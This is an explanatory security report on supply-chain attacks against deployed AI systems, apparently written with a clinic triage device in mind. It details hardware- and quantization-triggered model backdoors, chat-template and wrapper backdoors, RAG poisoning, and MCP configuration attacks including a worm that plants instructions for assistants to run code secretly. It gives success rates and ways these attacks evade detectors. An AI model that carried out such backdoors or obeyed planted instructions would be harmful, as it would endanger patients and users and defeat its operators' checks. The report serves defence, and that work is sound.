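1. The attacker changes one to three of the network's units, or neurons, so that they give unusually high values when a picture contains a trigger, such as a small square.
2. A tiny circuit on the chip watches one or more bits of those values.
3. When the values cross a threshold, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen label above all the others.

On an ordinary computer, the high values have no further effect and the model labels the picture correctly. Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four image collections, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. Pictures with the trigger received the attacker's label at most 0.6% of the time without the malicious circuit. When the circuit was present, the rate rose to 100% for the version with one altered neuron and between 93% and 100% for the version with three. Accuracy on normal pictures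 fell by less than three percentage points.

The HAMLOCK paper then tests six backdoor detectors and compares HAMLOCK with DFBA, an older backdoor contained entirely in the weights. In the scores below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detectors | HAMLOCK | DFBA |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which look for backdoored models | 0% detected | 0% detected |
| IBD-PSC and TED, which look for trigger pictures using the model's internals | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.89 to 1.0 |
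| STRIP and BBCaL, which use only inputs and outputs | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.63 |

Neural Cleanse and MNTD detected HAMLOCK 0% of the time, but they also missed DFBA, the older backdoor, so their failure is weak evidence that HAMLOCK is harder to detect. IBD-PSC and TED provide stronger evidence because they caught DFBA almost every time but did no better than guessing on HAMLOCK, whose model never mislabels anything and so gives them nothing to find. STRIP and BBCaL also did no better than guessing when Amgain and colleagues ran them on the complete system with the circuit active.

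Retraining the model didn't help much either. The attack that altered one neuron still succeeded every time, and the version that altered three succeeded at least about 90% of the time.

The evidence about the chip is weaker. Amgain and colleagues call the circuits undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests, arguing that such tests would be impractical. Using chip-design software, they estimate that the circuits add at most 0.1% to the chip's area. The extra power is below 0.05% for most designs but 3.4% for one, and someone should test whether that increase can be detected before calling the circuit undetectable.

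A customer who trained a clean model could use a hash to detect that the manufacturer had altered the weights, but would have to read the weights back from the finished chip, which Amgain and colleagues consider practically impossible. A malicious chip could also return the clean weights instead of the altered ones.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

Compressing a model can activate a backdoor without any special hardware. This matters because most customer devices can run a large model only in compressed form.

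Compression rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore compress to the same model, even if they behave differently. An attacker can prepare a harmful compressed model and publish a full-precision version that behaves well but rounds to the harmful one.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* showed that this works on language models, after earlier research on small image classifiers. One altered model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, but produced insecure code once a user compressed it with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method. Other altered models refused harmless requests or inserted the attacker's content into their answers. A triage assistant that refuses to rate certain patients could do real harm, and the company might mistake the refusals for a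 side effect of compression.

Later attacks need even less from the user. Many inference programs compile a model before running it, merging and reordering its calculations to make it faster, and this slightly changes the rounding. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that stay dormant until compilation, with an average success rate of 90% across four open language models and four tasks, one of them medical. The altered models passed standard safety tests run without compilation, and their accuracy on normal inputs stayed close to 100%.

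The danger is greater when the device compresses or compiles the model itself. A developer who compresses a model once and ships the result can test the compressed file. But some inference programs compress the weights as they load them, and compilation often happens on the device too. The file on disk is then still the publisher's full-precision original with a valid signature, and the harmful version exists only in memory.

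### When every check passes

Suppose the clinic company downloads a base model with a backdoor of this kind and tests its finished product on rented NVIDIA servers. The tests go well, so the company signs the file. At the clinic, the box verifies the signature and starts up securely. If the company asks for an attestation, the box correctly reports the expected hash. The model still behaves differently for the nurse than it did in the company's tests.

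These attacks work without breaking the signature, the build record or the attestation, because those identify only the file, while the model's behaviour depends on the file, the chip, the drivers and the inference program together. The signed manifest could list the whole combination, and the box could be set to run the model only on combinations that the company has tested. This would not itself find a backdoor, but it would ensure that testing had covered the combination on which the backdoor might act.

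These attacks remain demonstrations by researchers. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents involving AI chips have not been widely observed, although backdoors have been documented in other kinds of chips. Ordinary backdoors, which react to particular inputs on any hardware, are much easier to make, which matters to a company with limited time. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes altered coding models that took a single graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours to produce. When asked to change the Linux kernel, the models inserted malicious code every time.

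### Testing on the device itself

According to Antipov's summary, CertiK mainly advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run, and testing it again after any change of hardware, drivers or inference program. Such an audit would have detected Weight2Shell, because a plain greeting was enough to open Calculator on the Mac.

The test machine has to match the product closely. Möller and colleagues used an A100 divided into virtual parts, and in some models the difference between the divided and the undivided chip was enough to trigger the backdoor. The clinic company should therefore test each box exactly as it ships. Covering every combination of three box models, two driver versions and two inference programs takes 12 rounds of tests.

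It can learn more from each round by running the same cases on a server and comparing the answers. If one machine refuses and the other replies in full, the difference deserves investigation, even if nobody had decided in advance which answer was right. Subtler backdoors take more cases to detect. If a clean model wrote insecure code in 5% of its answers and a backdoor raised that to 15%, ten prompts would produce on average 0.5 and 1.5 bad answers, a difference nobody would notice. With 200 prompts, the averages would be 10 and 30.

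Testing on the right hardware will not reveal a backdoor that also requires a particular input, unless the tests include that input. HAMLOCK activates only when its trigger is present on its chip, and the altered image classifiers misclassify only the images the attacker chose.

For classifiers, a company could instead make the model less sensitive to small shifts. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) proposes widening the gap between the scores of the suspected target label and its strongest rival, so that neither a trigger nor a change to the model, such as compression, can alter which label scores highest. It also concludes that no earlier defence covered both ordinary backdoors and those activated by such changes to the model. A wider gap would help little against HAMLOCK, whose circuit can add as much to a score as necessary.

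### Limiting what a bad model can do

The damage from Weight2Shell's tool call depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do. A triage assistant has no reason to run system commands, so the company could leave that tool off the clinic box. This would work even if the company never found the backdoor.

Network limits help in a similar way. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) discusses a 35 MB adapter that researchers trained with 270 examples on one graphics processor. Whenever a model with this adapter received confidential drug research, it copied the data to an outside address and then answered normally. Letting the device contact only a few approved addresses would block the transfer. Red Hat therefore recommends strict limits on what the running model can reach.

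A triage model can still harm a patient through its answers alone. In CertiK's experiment with refusals, the model called no tools, so no permission setting would have changed its answers. Limiting a triage device's tools therefore protects the clinic's data and computers better than it protects patients.

### Scanning the weights

A scanner tries to detect a backdoor before anyone deploys the model. Much of the work on scanners concerns LoRA adapters, the most common type of adapter, because they are small and widely shared. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presented a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

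Another method looks for backdoors without running the model, so the scanner's own hardware doesn't matter. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) treats an adapter as tables of numbers, measures whether its changes are spread over many directions or concentrated in a few, and flags adapters that deviate from the normal pattern. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, the method reached 97% accuracy with under 2% false alarms, according to the paper's conference abstract. It also separated clean from poisoned adapters for two other model families.

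Those figures are less useful to someone who scans many adapters. If a public hub held 10,000 adapters and ten were poisoned, a scan with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 200 clean ones. Even if it caught all ten poisoned adapters, fewer than one in 20 of the flagged adapters would be poisoned. The clinic company uses one adapter, so it would only have to examine that adapter more closely after a false alarm.

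The company would have to scan the adapter before merging it into the base model, because afterwards there is no separate table to examine. The poisoned adapters in the tests reacted to words or contexts, not hardware, so the scan's accuracy may not carry over to an attack like FloatDoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for whole models that makes no assumption about the trigger. It looks for systematic differences in how backdoored models behave, then tries to extract the trigger. But a scanner that observes behaviour has to run the model, and if it does so on an NVIDIA server, the tool request in a model like CertiK's could stay hidden.

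Scanners that look only at existing weights can also miss a change to the model's structure. A talk at an OWASP (2026) security conference presented a working backdoor made of 136 kilobytes of new weights inserted between two layers of a Cisco security model. Malicious conversion tools can add such parts too, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025). In one experiment the paper cites, a structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers erased all the weights and retrained the model on clean data, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary backdoor.

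To find these parts, a scanner must check the model's structure as well as its numbers. Guardian, a commercial scanner, has flagged such structures in models on Hugging Face, but Childress and colleagues found no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger them, so they treat the flagged models as suspicious, not as confirmed attacks.

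## Tampered prompt templates and retrieval settings

Without changing the model, the clinic's IT contractor could edit the prompt template, which is the text that surrounds each of the nurse's questions, or change which guideline passages are sent with the question. A scan of the model's weights and structure would not reveal either change.

### How a template changes every conversation

The template adds its standing instructions to every question a nurse types. If the contractor inserts an instruction to rate chest pain as routine, that instruction is part of every conversation from then on. The weights have not changed, so their hash still matches.

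Because the template is a program, an attacker can also make it add the sentence only when a question contains a chosen phrase. For all other questions, the altered template produces the same text as the original, which makes it a backdoor outside the model's weights.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* tests this on 18 open models from seven families. The researchers added fewer than ten lines to each template. When a question contained an ordinary polite phrase, the template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions then fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, it stayed within about two percentage points of normal. The wrong answers sounded confident. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla arrived in the United States.

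Larger models followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Accuracy fell to 19% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and to 0.2% for one with 70 billion. Similarly, accuracy fell to 17% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and to 2% for one with 72 billion. Upgrading to a more capable model would therefore not protect the clinic, and might make the attack more effective.

The researchers also gave a shopping agent an altered template. In all four trials that reached a checkout page, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

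Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files, because the scans look for malicious code and a template contains only ordinary conditional statements. The company told the researchers that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

A hub could also have someone review every distinct template. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours and then review new ones as they arrived. An attacker could disguise the condition, for example by encoding its trigger phrase, but a reviewer could reject files that contain unexplained encoded text.

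The clinic company has an easier task because it uses only one template. It can compare the template in the downloaded file with the one the model's developer published, read any differences, and include the approved version in its signed manifest. A later edit by the contractor would fail the check unless he could disable it.

### Code that changes the answer afterwards

Templates act before the model runs. Most products also have wrapper code, which builds the prompt and formats the answer for display. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes a three-step attack that pairs an unaltered model with an altered wrapper and a metadata file.

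1. The attacker hides a short marker in the wrapper and puts two values in the metadata. One is a keyed hash of the marker, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The other is a hash of the wrapper's own text, ignoring spacing and comments.
2. After the model has answered, the wrapper computes both values again and compares them with the metadata.
3. If both match, the wrapper changes the answer before the user sees it. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

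Someone who inspects only the metadata sees two strings that look like an ordinary integrity check, but someone who reads the wrapper carefully could find the code that changes the answer.

The researchers tried this with 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a harmless banner as the change. The condition worked every time, and the banner appeared in 90% to 100% of answers. These rates are weak evidence about the models, because the wrapper adds the banner after the model has finished answering.

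The paper's main test of defences used five of the models.

| Defence | Answers still altered |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Scanning the metadata | 73–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, a filter for suspicious text | 68–76% |
| Signing the model but not the wrapper or metadata | 75–82% |

The share of altered answers fell by 12 to 23 percentage points with partial signing, which is odd because a signature can't affect a wrapper it doesn't cover. The paper attributes missing banners to the way the test displayed, parsed and filtered answers, but this doesn't explain why signing made a difference. Whatever caused that drop may also have caused much of the drop for the other defences, so the table is weak evidence that the scanners helped at all.

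Signing the wrapper and metadata along with the model would block the attack "by construction", according to the paper, which includes no test of this. The claim is right if someone alters the files after the company signs them. But the attacker in the paper is a developer who publishes a malicious package. If the clinic company copied that developer's wrapper into its product, the company would sign the malicious code.

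The researchers propose a tool that checks the wrapper against a trusted hash whenever the model answers and records which version was running. The tool stopped the attack in their test and added less than 0.5% to the response time. It needs a clean wrapper to compare against, so it would not help a company that had approved the malicious one.

The attack is also difficult in practice because the secret key is not in the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the wrapper runs. A stranger who only publishes files has no obvious way to do this. The contractor could supply the key, but he could more easily edit the wrapper directly. The simpler template backdoor is probably the greater danger.

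The paper also reports that altered wrappers barely changed the models' scores on standard tasks. Accuracy in classifying film reviews, for example, fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The drop was small because the scoring program picked out the label and ignored the banner. A clinic company that checks only the urgency rating in its canary cases would miss an added sentence telling the patient to wait until Monday. It should compare the whole text that appears on the nurse's screen.

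### Four ways to change what the model reads

The clinic box uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that it looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The box stores these vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the box converts it too and scores each passage by

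similarity = (*q·d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

where *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. This is the cosine of the angle between them, so a passage that points in the same direction as the question scores 1. The highest-scoring passages go into the prompt.

Suppose five guideline passages about chest pain score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.70, and the box fetches the three with the highest scores. The passage scoring 0.77 warns that a heart attack can cause only mild pain in people with diabetes. An attacker could stop that warning from reaching the model in four ways.

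| Change | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Adding a document | An inserted passage scores 0.85, so the model reads the passages scoring 0.85, 0.82 and 0.79 |
| Replacing the index | The new index leaves out the warning, and the passage scoring 0.74 takes its place |
| Swapping the embedding model | All the scores change, and the warning may fall below three other passages |
| Changing a filter or the number fetched | Fetching two passages instead of three drops the warning, as does requiring a score of at least 0.78 |

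Adding a document gives the model a false passage in place of a true one. Changing how many passages the system fetches takes a single keystroke and leaves every document genuine, so an audit of the documents would find nothing wrong. Swapping the embedding model is cruder because the stored vectors came from the old model. The new scores would be close to meaningless unless the attacker also rebuilt the index, and nurses might notice irrelevant guidelines.

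The signed manifest therefore has to cover the embedding model and the settings as well as the documents and index. The company could also keep a set of test questions and record which passages the system should retrieve for each. This check would detect any of the four changes that altered the passages retrieved for a test question, and comparing two lists of passages is much easier than judging whether an answer has changed in meaning.

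Research on attacks has focused on added documents. *UniC-RAG* (2025) assumes that the attacker can insert texts but cannot alter any other component. *InceptionRAG* (2026) also rules out changing or deleting existing documents. Those assumptions fit a public website or a shared wiki, but the contractor at the clinic could make all four changes.

### PoisonedRAG and its successors

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the document store without being able to read the store or query the model. Each text has to score highly enough for the system to fetch it, and then lead the model to give the false answer. In the simpler version, each text is the question followed by about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that support the false answer.

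The attack covered 100 questions from each of three public sets. For each question, the attacker added five texts and the system fetched five. The table shows the share of questions for which PaLM 2, a Google model, returned the attacker's answer. The last column shows that share when another model reworded the question before the search as a defence.

| Question set | Genuine texts in the store | Attack succeeded | With the question reworded |
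|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 79% |

Success rates ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models, and the attack worked about equally well with three different embedding models. Removing duplicate texts made no difference. Looking for unnatural wording also failed, since GPT-4 writes fluently.

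The set-up favoured the attacker, though. On Natural Questions, 96% of the fetched texts were malicious, so the model usually received no genuine evidence. The attack succeeded less often when the system fetched more than five texts and some of them had to be genuine.

Later attacks need only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, in which the document calls the correct answer outdated rather than just contradicting it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) adds a claim that several sources agree on the new answer.

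*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested CorruptRAG on 921 questions, with one malicious passage among the ten that an ordinary system fetched. On questions the system had previously answered correctly, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time. It succeeded 24.4% of the time against a design in which the model writes small programs to search and cross-check a much larger body of text. Both designs used GPT-5-mini and were about 92% accurate without an attack. The safer design might be too slow for a clinic box, and a small local model might not cross-check as well.

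Korn also tried a debate between ten copies of the model, each given one passage. That system failed to answer 41.4% of questions even without an attack, although differences from the original debate design may partly explain this.

An attacker may not know how a nurse will word a question, so UniC-RAG uses about 100 texts to target many questions at once. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes false rules that rank highly for all kinds of questions in a store of only 60 rules, which is much closer to the size of a clinic's store than Wikipedia is. A small store probably helps the attacker, because fewer genuine passages compete for each place in the search results.

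Some published success rates may overstate how well attacks work when documents arrive by the normal route. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks work well only if the system does not preprocess documents, for example by splitting long ones into pieces, and that slight rewording can halve the attacks' effect. An attacker who writes directly to the index on a device would avoid this problem.

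He would also face few obstacles in the search software. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that FAISS, a widely used search library, does not track who owns a document or who may change it, so the surrounding program has to enforce ownership and permissions. The paper tests a layered defence against an attacker who does not know the defence exists. The contractor could read its settings, so he would be harder to stop than that attacker.

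### Tampering on the device itself

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) names tampering with the local index as a major risk for on-device systems. Few experiments appear to have tested this, though two recent studies come close to testing it.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) covers an attacker who rewrites passages after the system has selected them, which includes editing the document store in place. The test machine resembled a clinic box, with 8 GB of memory and a compressed Llama model that read three passages per question. The study measures how the model responds to altered passages but does not test whether the device could have detected the edit.

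Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, ran their attack on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, but the tampering happened before the files reached it. Small devices often receive passages with precomputed vectors because computing them takes time; the Pi needed about 29 minutes for 950 passages. A dishonest employee at the publisher can pair harmless text with a vector that doesn't match it. A reviewer who reads the text finds nothing wrong, and the signature is valid.

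The obvious defence is for the device to compute each vector itself and compare. Rounding differs between machines, so it has to accept vectors that are only nearly the same. The attacker can use that tolerance to turn a passage's vector towards the question. If the device accepts any vector whose similarity to its own is at least *τ*, a rival can take first place from the correct passage whenever

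(angle of rival to question) − (angle of correct passage to question) < arccos *τ*

In the chest pain example, the top two passages score 0.82 and 0.79, which correspond to angles of 34.9° and 37.8°, a gap of 2.9°. A tolerance of 0.99 allows a turn of 8.1°, enough to lift the second passage's score from 0.79 to about 0.87. A turn of that size would also lift the fifth-place passage to second. A tolerance of 0.999 allows only 2.6°, which is less than the gap, so the top passage would stay first.

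Gaps this small were common. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set one tolerance by measuring how far a compressed embedding model differed from the full-precision version. With that tolerance, an attacker could take first place for 98% to 100% of questions. On the Pi, the attack cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 39% even though the device checked the vectors.

Their solution is to round vectors to coarse steps before comparing them, so that tiny differences usually disappear. The device decides how to round borderline values and keeps its own rounded version, so the publisher can't influence the result. This method accepted every honest vector in their samples on three kinds of computer. While it ran, the language model on the same device generated text 23% to 31% more slowly. A clinic device that updates once a month could do the work overnight.

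The method assumes that the attacker can't alter the device's embedding model, settings or checking program. It therefore protects against a dishonest publisher but not against the contractor.

### Why a store that changes every day is hard to sign

A clinic might add a note about a drug shortage, a new referral rule or a corrected case to its store on any day, and somebody would then have to sign the store again, as with Aletheia's case base. Computing the new hash is quick, because changing one passage in a Merkle tree of about a million means recalculating only 21 hashes. Deciding who should sign the result is harder. If the box holds the key, the contractor can make it sign his own changes. If the company holds the key, every note has to leave the clinic and wait for approval, and some notes may contain patient data.

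*Signed snapshots* avoid the problem for material that changes slowly. The company could sign the national guidelines once a month and keep them apart from the clinic's own notes. An edited guideline would then fail the signature check. Like firmware, snapshots need protection against rollback. Snapshots work less well for the clinic's notes. Signing the notes every midnight would leave each day's changes unprotected until then, and any false notes added that day would be signed along with the real ones.

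An *append-only log* suits the notes better. The box records each addition, correction and deletion, and each record includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old record invalidates every later hash. The contractor could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate the hashes, so the box should regularly send the latest hash to the company. For a large log, this hash reveals practically nothing about the patients. The log does not prevent someone from adding a false note, but after an incident it would show when the note appeared and which patients were assessed later.

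*Records of origin* attach a source, an author and an approval date to each passage. The box could then refuse unapproved passages or show the nurse where advice came from. Each record has to stay with its passage as the software splits, indexes and fetches it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists this as a goal for future systems. According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), the major vector databases do not appear to check the origin of stored vectors by default or keep a tamper-evident record of changes.

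*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a signature over each passage's hash, vector, date and author "to eliminate RAG database poisoning". The signature would expose later changes, but it would not eliminate poisoning. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis showed that an authorised signer can pair harmless text with a false vector, and an attacker using a clinician's stolen password could also produce properly signed notes.

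Splitting authority reduces that risk. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe a system in which a single key can add a passage, but changing an existing passage requires signatures from several editors. This protects the wording of the guidelines, but an added passage can still push a guideline out of the top three, as in the chest pain example. The clinic company could prevent this by reserving three places for signed guidelines and fetching local notes separately. The diabetes warning would then always reach the model, but so would the false note. In Korn's test, a single false passage usually outweighed the genuine ones.

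## Tampered tool configurations: MCPoison, TrustFall and a self-spreading worm

An attacker can make the clinic box give bad advice by altering a prompt template. If they alter a tool configuration, they can also make it run a program of their choice, whether or not the model calls that program. The best-documented cases come from programmers' computers, where AI coding assistants read the same kind of configuration file.

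### How a configuration entry starts a program

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). On the clinic box, the assistant could use MCP to look up a patient's medication through a separate program, known as a server in MCP even if it runs on the same machine. A look-up would take four steps.

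1. The assistant's software reads the tool configuration. Each entry has a name, a command to run and often some options.
2. The software runs each command, which starts a tool server.
3. Each server sends back the names of its tools and a description of each in ordinary language. The software adds these to the text that the model reads.
4. When the nurse asks about a patient, the model chooses a tool and writes a request. The software passes the request to the server and gives the model the result.

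Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), part of the standard's July 2026 version, specifies that the assistant's software launches a local server as a subprocess, a program that runs under its control. The 2024 version had the same rule. This is convenient because a local tool needs no network connection or password of its own. But anyone who can edit a configuration entry can choose what the computer runs in step 2, before the model reads anything, so even a model that refuses every harmful request offers no protection. The standard also recommends restarting a server that stops unexpectedly, so a malicious server may restart after a technician shuts it down.

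A proposal on the Model Context Protocol site describes a related concern. Software that installs tools with one click can run a command the user never sees, and people get used to accepting anything labeled "MCP server".

### MCPoison

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Programmers who work together usually share a project's files through an online repository, which passes each person's changes on to the others. The tool configuration can be one of these files. When Cursor found a new entry in it, it asked the user to approve the entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and ignored its contents. Check Point called the flaw MCPoison.

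An attacker could exploit it as follows:

1. The attacker adds a harmless entry to the shared project.
2. A colleague opens the project, sees the harmless command and approves it.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the name.
4. The colleague's computer receives the change, and Cursor runs the new command without asking. It does so again every time the colleague opens the project.

In the demonstration, the new command gave the researchers remote control of the victim's computer. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, an attacker could exploit it with either permission to change the shared project or existing access to write files on the victim's machine. A clinic's IT contractor already has that access to write files on the clinic's machines.

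Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt. The release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, so users had no particular reason to update quickly. Check Point published its findings on 5 August. According to the security company Tenable, nobody exploited MCPoison before the fix was available.

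### Approving the contents

One way to tie approval to contents is to store a hash. When the user approves an entry, the editor records

approval = (name, hash of command, options and environment settings)

Before each start, it computes the hash again and runs the command only if the two values match. This closes the gap that MCPoison used, but an approved entry only points to a program, such as a look-up script stored elsewhere on the disk.

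| Change after approval | Approval by name | Hash of the entry | Hash of the entry and the program's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry starts a different program | Runs | Asks again | Asks again |
| The entry passes new options to the same program | Runs | Asks again | Asks again |
| Someone edits the script | Runs | Runs | Asks again |
| The tool is a remote service, and its operator changes it | Runs | Runs | Runs |

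Many configuration entries fetch the newest version of a package each time they start. Hashing the entry alone would not detect new versions, including malicious ones. Hashing the package would cause a prompt at each release, so the entry should name one exact version.

Cursor prompts users again even if the only change is an added space. An editor could avoid some of these needless prompts by converting the entry to a fixed form before hashing it. This would help because people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them. But the fixed form must include every field that can affect what runs, and a programmer could easily forget one.

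As with any stored hash, the attacker must not be able to overwrite the approval record, so the editor must at least keep it outside the shared project.

A prompt would make no sense on the clinic box, because a nurse can't judge whether a command is safe. The company's signed manifest would have to replace the prompt there.

### TrustFall

In MCPoison, the attacker changes an entry after approval. A project can also contain malicious entries from the start. *TrustFall*, which the security company Adversa AI published on 7 May 2026, examines how four command-line coding assistants handle such projects. When users open a new folder, each assistant asks whether they trust that folder. If they say yes, the assistant can start the tool servers that the folder defines. Yes is preselected, so users only have to press Enter once to accept.

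| Assistant | Dialog warns about tool servers | Dialog lists them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | No | No |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No |

Adversa AI examined Claude Code most closely. The attack needs two settings files in the project, one that defines a tool server and one that approves it in advance. The server runs with all the user's permissions, so it can read passwords and other projects anywhere on the computer. An attacker can put the whole malicious program in the configuration entry, where a scanner that checks only for suspicious program files won't find it. Adversa AI demonstrated the attack by opening the calculator app.

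Anthropic's security team reviewed the report and declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. In its view, the trust dialog is the security boundary, and a user who accepts it consents to the whole project configuration. Tool servers start after the user has answered the dialog, as Anthropic intends, whereas in an earlier flaw that it fixed in October 2025, they started before the user had answered.

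Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but calls the consent uninformed. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that the project's tool configuration could run code, and it let users trust the folder with its tools switched off. The newer dialog omits both the warning and that option. It asks about "a project you created or one you trust" and says Claude will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although a tool server can reach far beyond the folder. Adversa AI also points to another project setting, which lets Claude use its built-in tools without asking. That setting triggers a red warning with "No, exit" preselected, while the setting that approves tool servers triggers no warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them, so its absence on the other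 does not mean a boundary is missing.

Anthropic has a good case for its boundary, because anyone who builds or tests a downloaded project usually runs its code with full rights anyway. But people also open unfamiliar projects just to read them or to ask the assistant whether they are safe, and for them the dialog is the only barrier. Adversa AI's best argument concerns the word "here", because the dialog describes a narrower permission than the user gives. Its claim that the lack of informed consent is "not a close question" is weaker, because Adversa AI did not test what users understood. Gemini CLI's dialog shows that a vendor can list the servers, though a programmer who clicks through such prompts dozens of times a week may not read the list either.

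The consent argument is weakest on build servers, where Claude Code often runs unattended and shows no dialog. Anthropic's official add-on for GitHub turns on a project's tool servers automatically. If a company runs it on changes that outsiders propose, an outsider can add a malicious tool server and read the passwords available to the build job. Adversa AI demonstrated this on its own project with a planted secret. The engineer who set up the job may have trusted the project, but could not have agreed to a change that did not exist yet. If the clinic company kept its release key on such a server, an outsider could get malicious files signed.

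The vendors' fixes have been narrow. Besides the October 2025 fix, Anthropic stopped project settings from redirecting Claude's traffic to an attacker in January 2026, and in March it stopped them from skipping the trust dialog. It had made no change in response to TrustFall when Adversa AI published its findings. Adversa AI found the same behaviour in the other three assistants only after Anthropic had replied. It treated this as a shared convention that a report to one vendor could not fix, so it presents no response from Google, Cursor or GitHub. Cursor's fix for MCPoison would not stop TrustFall, because TrustFall changes nothing after the user gives approval.

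Adversa AI recommends a separate dialog that lists each tool server and has "No" selected by default. It also wants assistants to ignore any setting inside a project that approves the project's own tools.

### The Mini Shai-Hulud worm

MCPoison and TrustFall are demonstrations, but attackers have used Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), since April 2026. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* calls it the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through the sessions of AI coding agents.

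It gets in through a compromised software package, as in the LiteLLM attack, but then spreads without the attackers' help. Microsoft describes how a variant from August works:

1. A programmer installs an infected package, which runs the worm before the installation has finished.
2. The worm searches the computer for passwords and access keys, including those for GitHub and for npm, the main index of JavaScript packages.
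3. With the npm keys, it downloads other packages that the victim can publish, adds itself and releases them as minor updates.
4. With the GitHub keys, it writes settings for Claude and the code editor VS Code into the victim's repositories.

In its last step, the worm abuses legitimate features of two programming tools. Claude Code can run a command at the start of every session, which programmers use to prepare their working environment, and VS Code can run a task when someone opens a folder. The worm adds commands that start it again. Opening a shared project can therefore infect a colleague who never installed the infected package. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks such attacks, reports that the worm writes its file into up to fifty branches, or parallel versions, of each repository. According to the news site VentureBeat, uninstalling the package leaves these settings in place.

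Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) found that the worm also searches the user's home folder for the settings of many other assistants, including Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The worm adds its command alongside any existing ones, so the programmer's own set-up keeps working. Some assistants also read a file of written rules, where the worm inserts an instruction to run its program without telling the user.

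Tenable found one sample wrapped in a long comment that asked how to make weapons of mass destruction. A security scanner built on a language model may refuse to process such a file and so never examine the malware. Tenable therefore advises treating a refusal as a warning sign.

#### How far it spread

The worm's first targets, in April, were packages related to the business software company SAP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). On 11 May it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, in about six minutes. At least one of these packages normally has more than 12 million downloads a week. VentureBeat reports that within 48 hours the campaign had reached 172 packages and 403 malicious versions. OpenAI, one of the victims, told The Hacker News that the attack affected two employees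 and took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories.

Another wave on 19 May hit about 323 packages through one stolen account, according to Sonar. The worm's toolkit became public the same month. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a variant called Miasma, which infected 32 Red Hat packages on 1 June and 57 other packages on 3 June, then stopped using package managers. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that Miasma used seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor.

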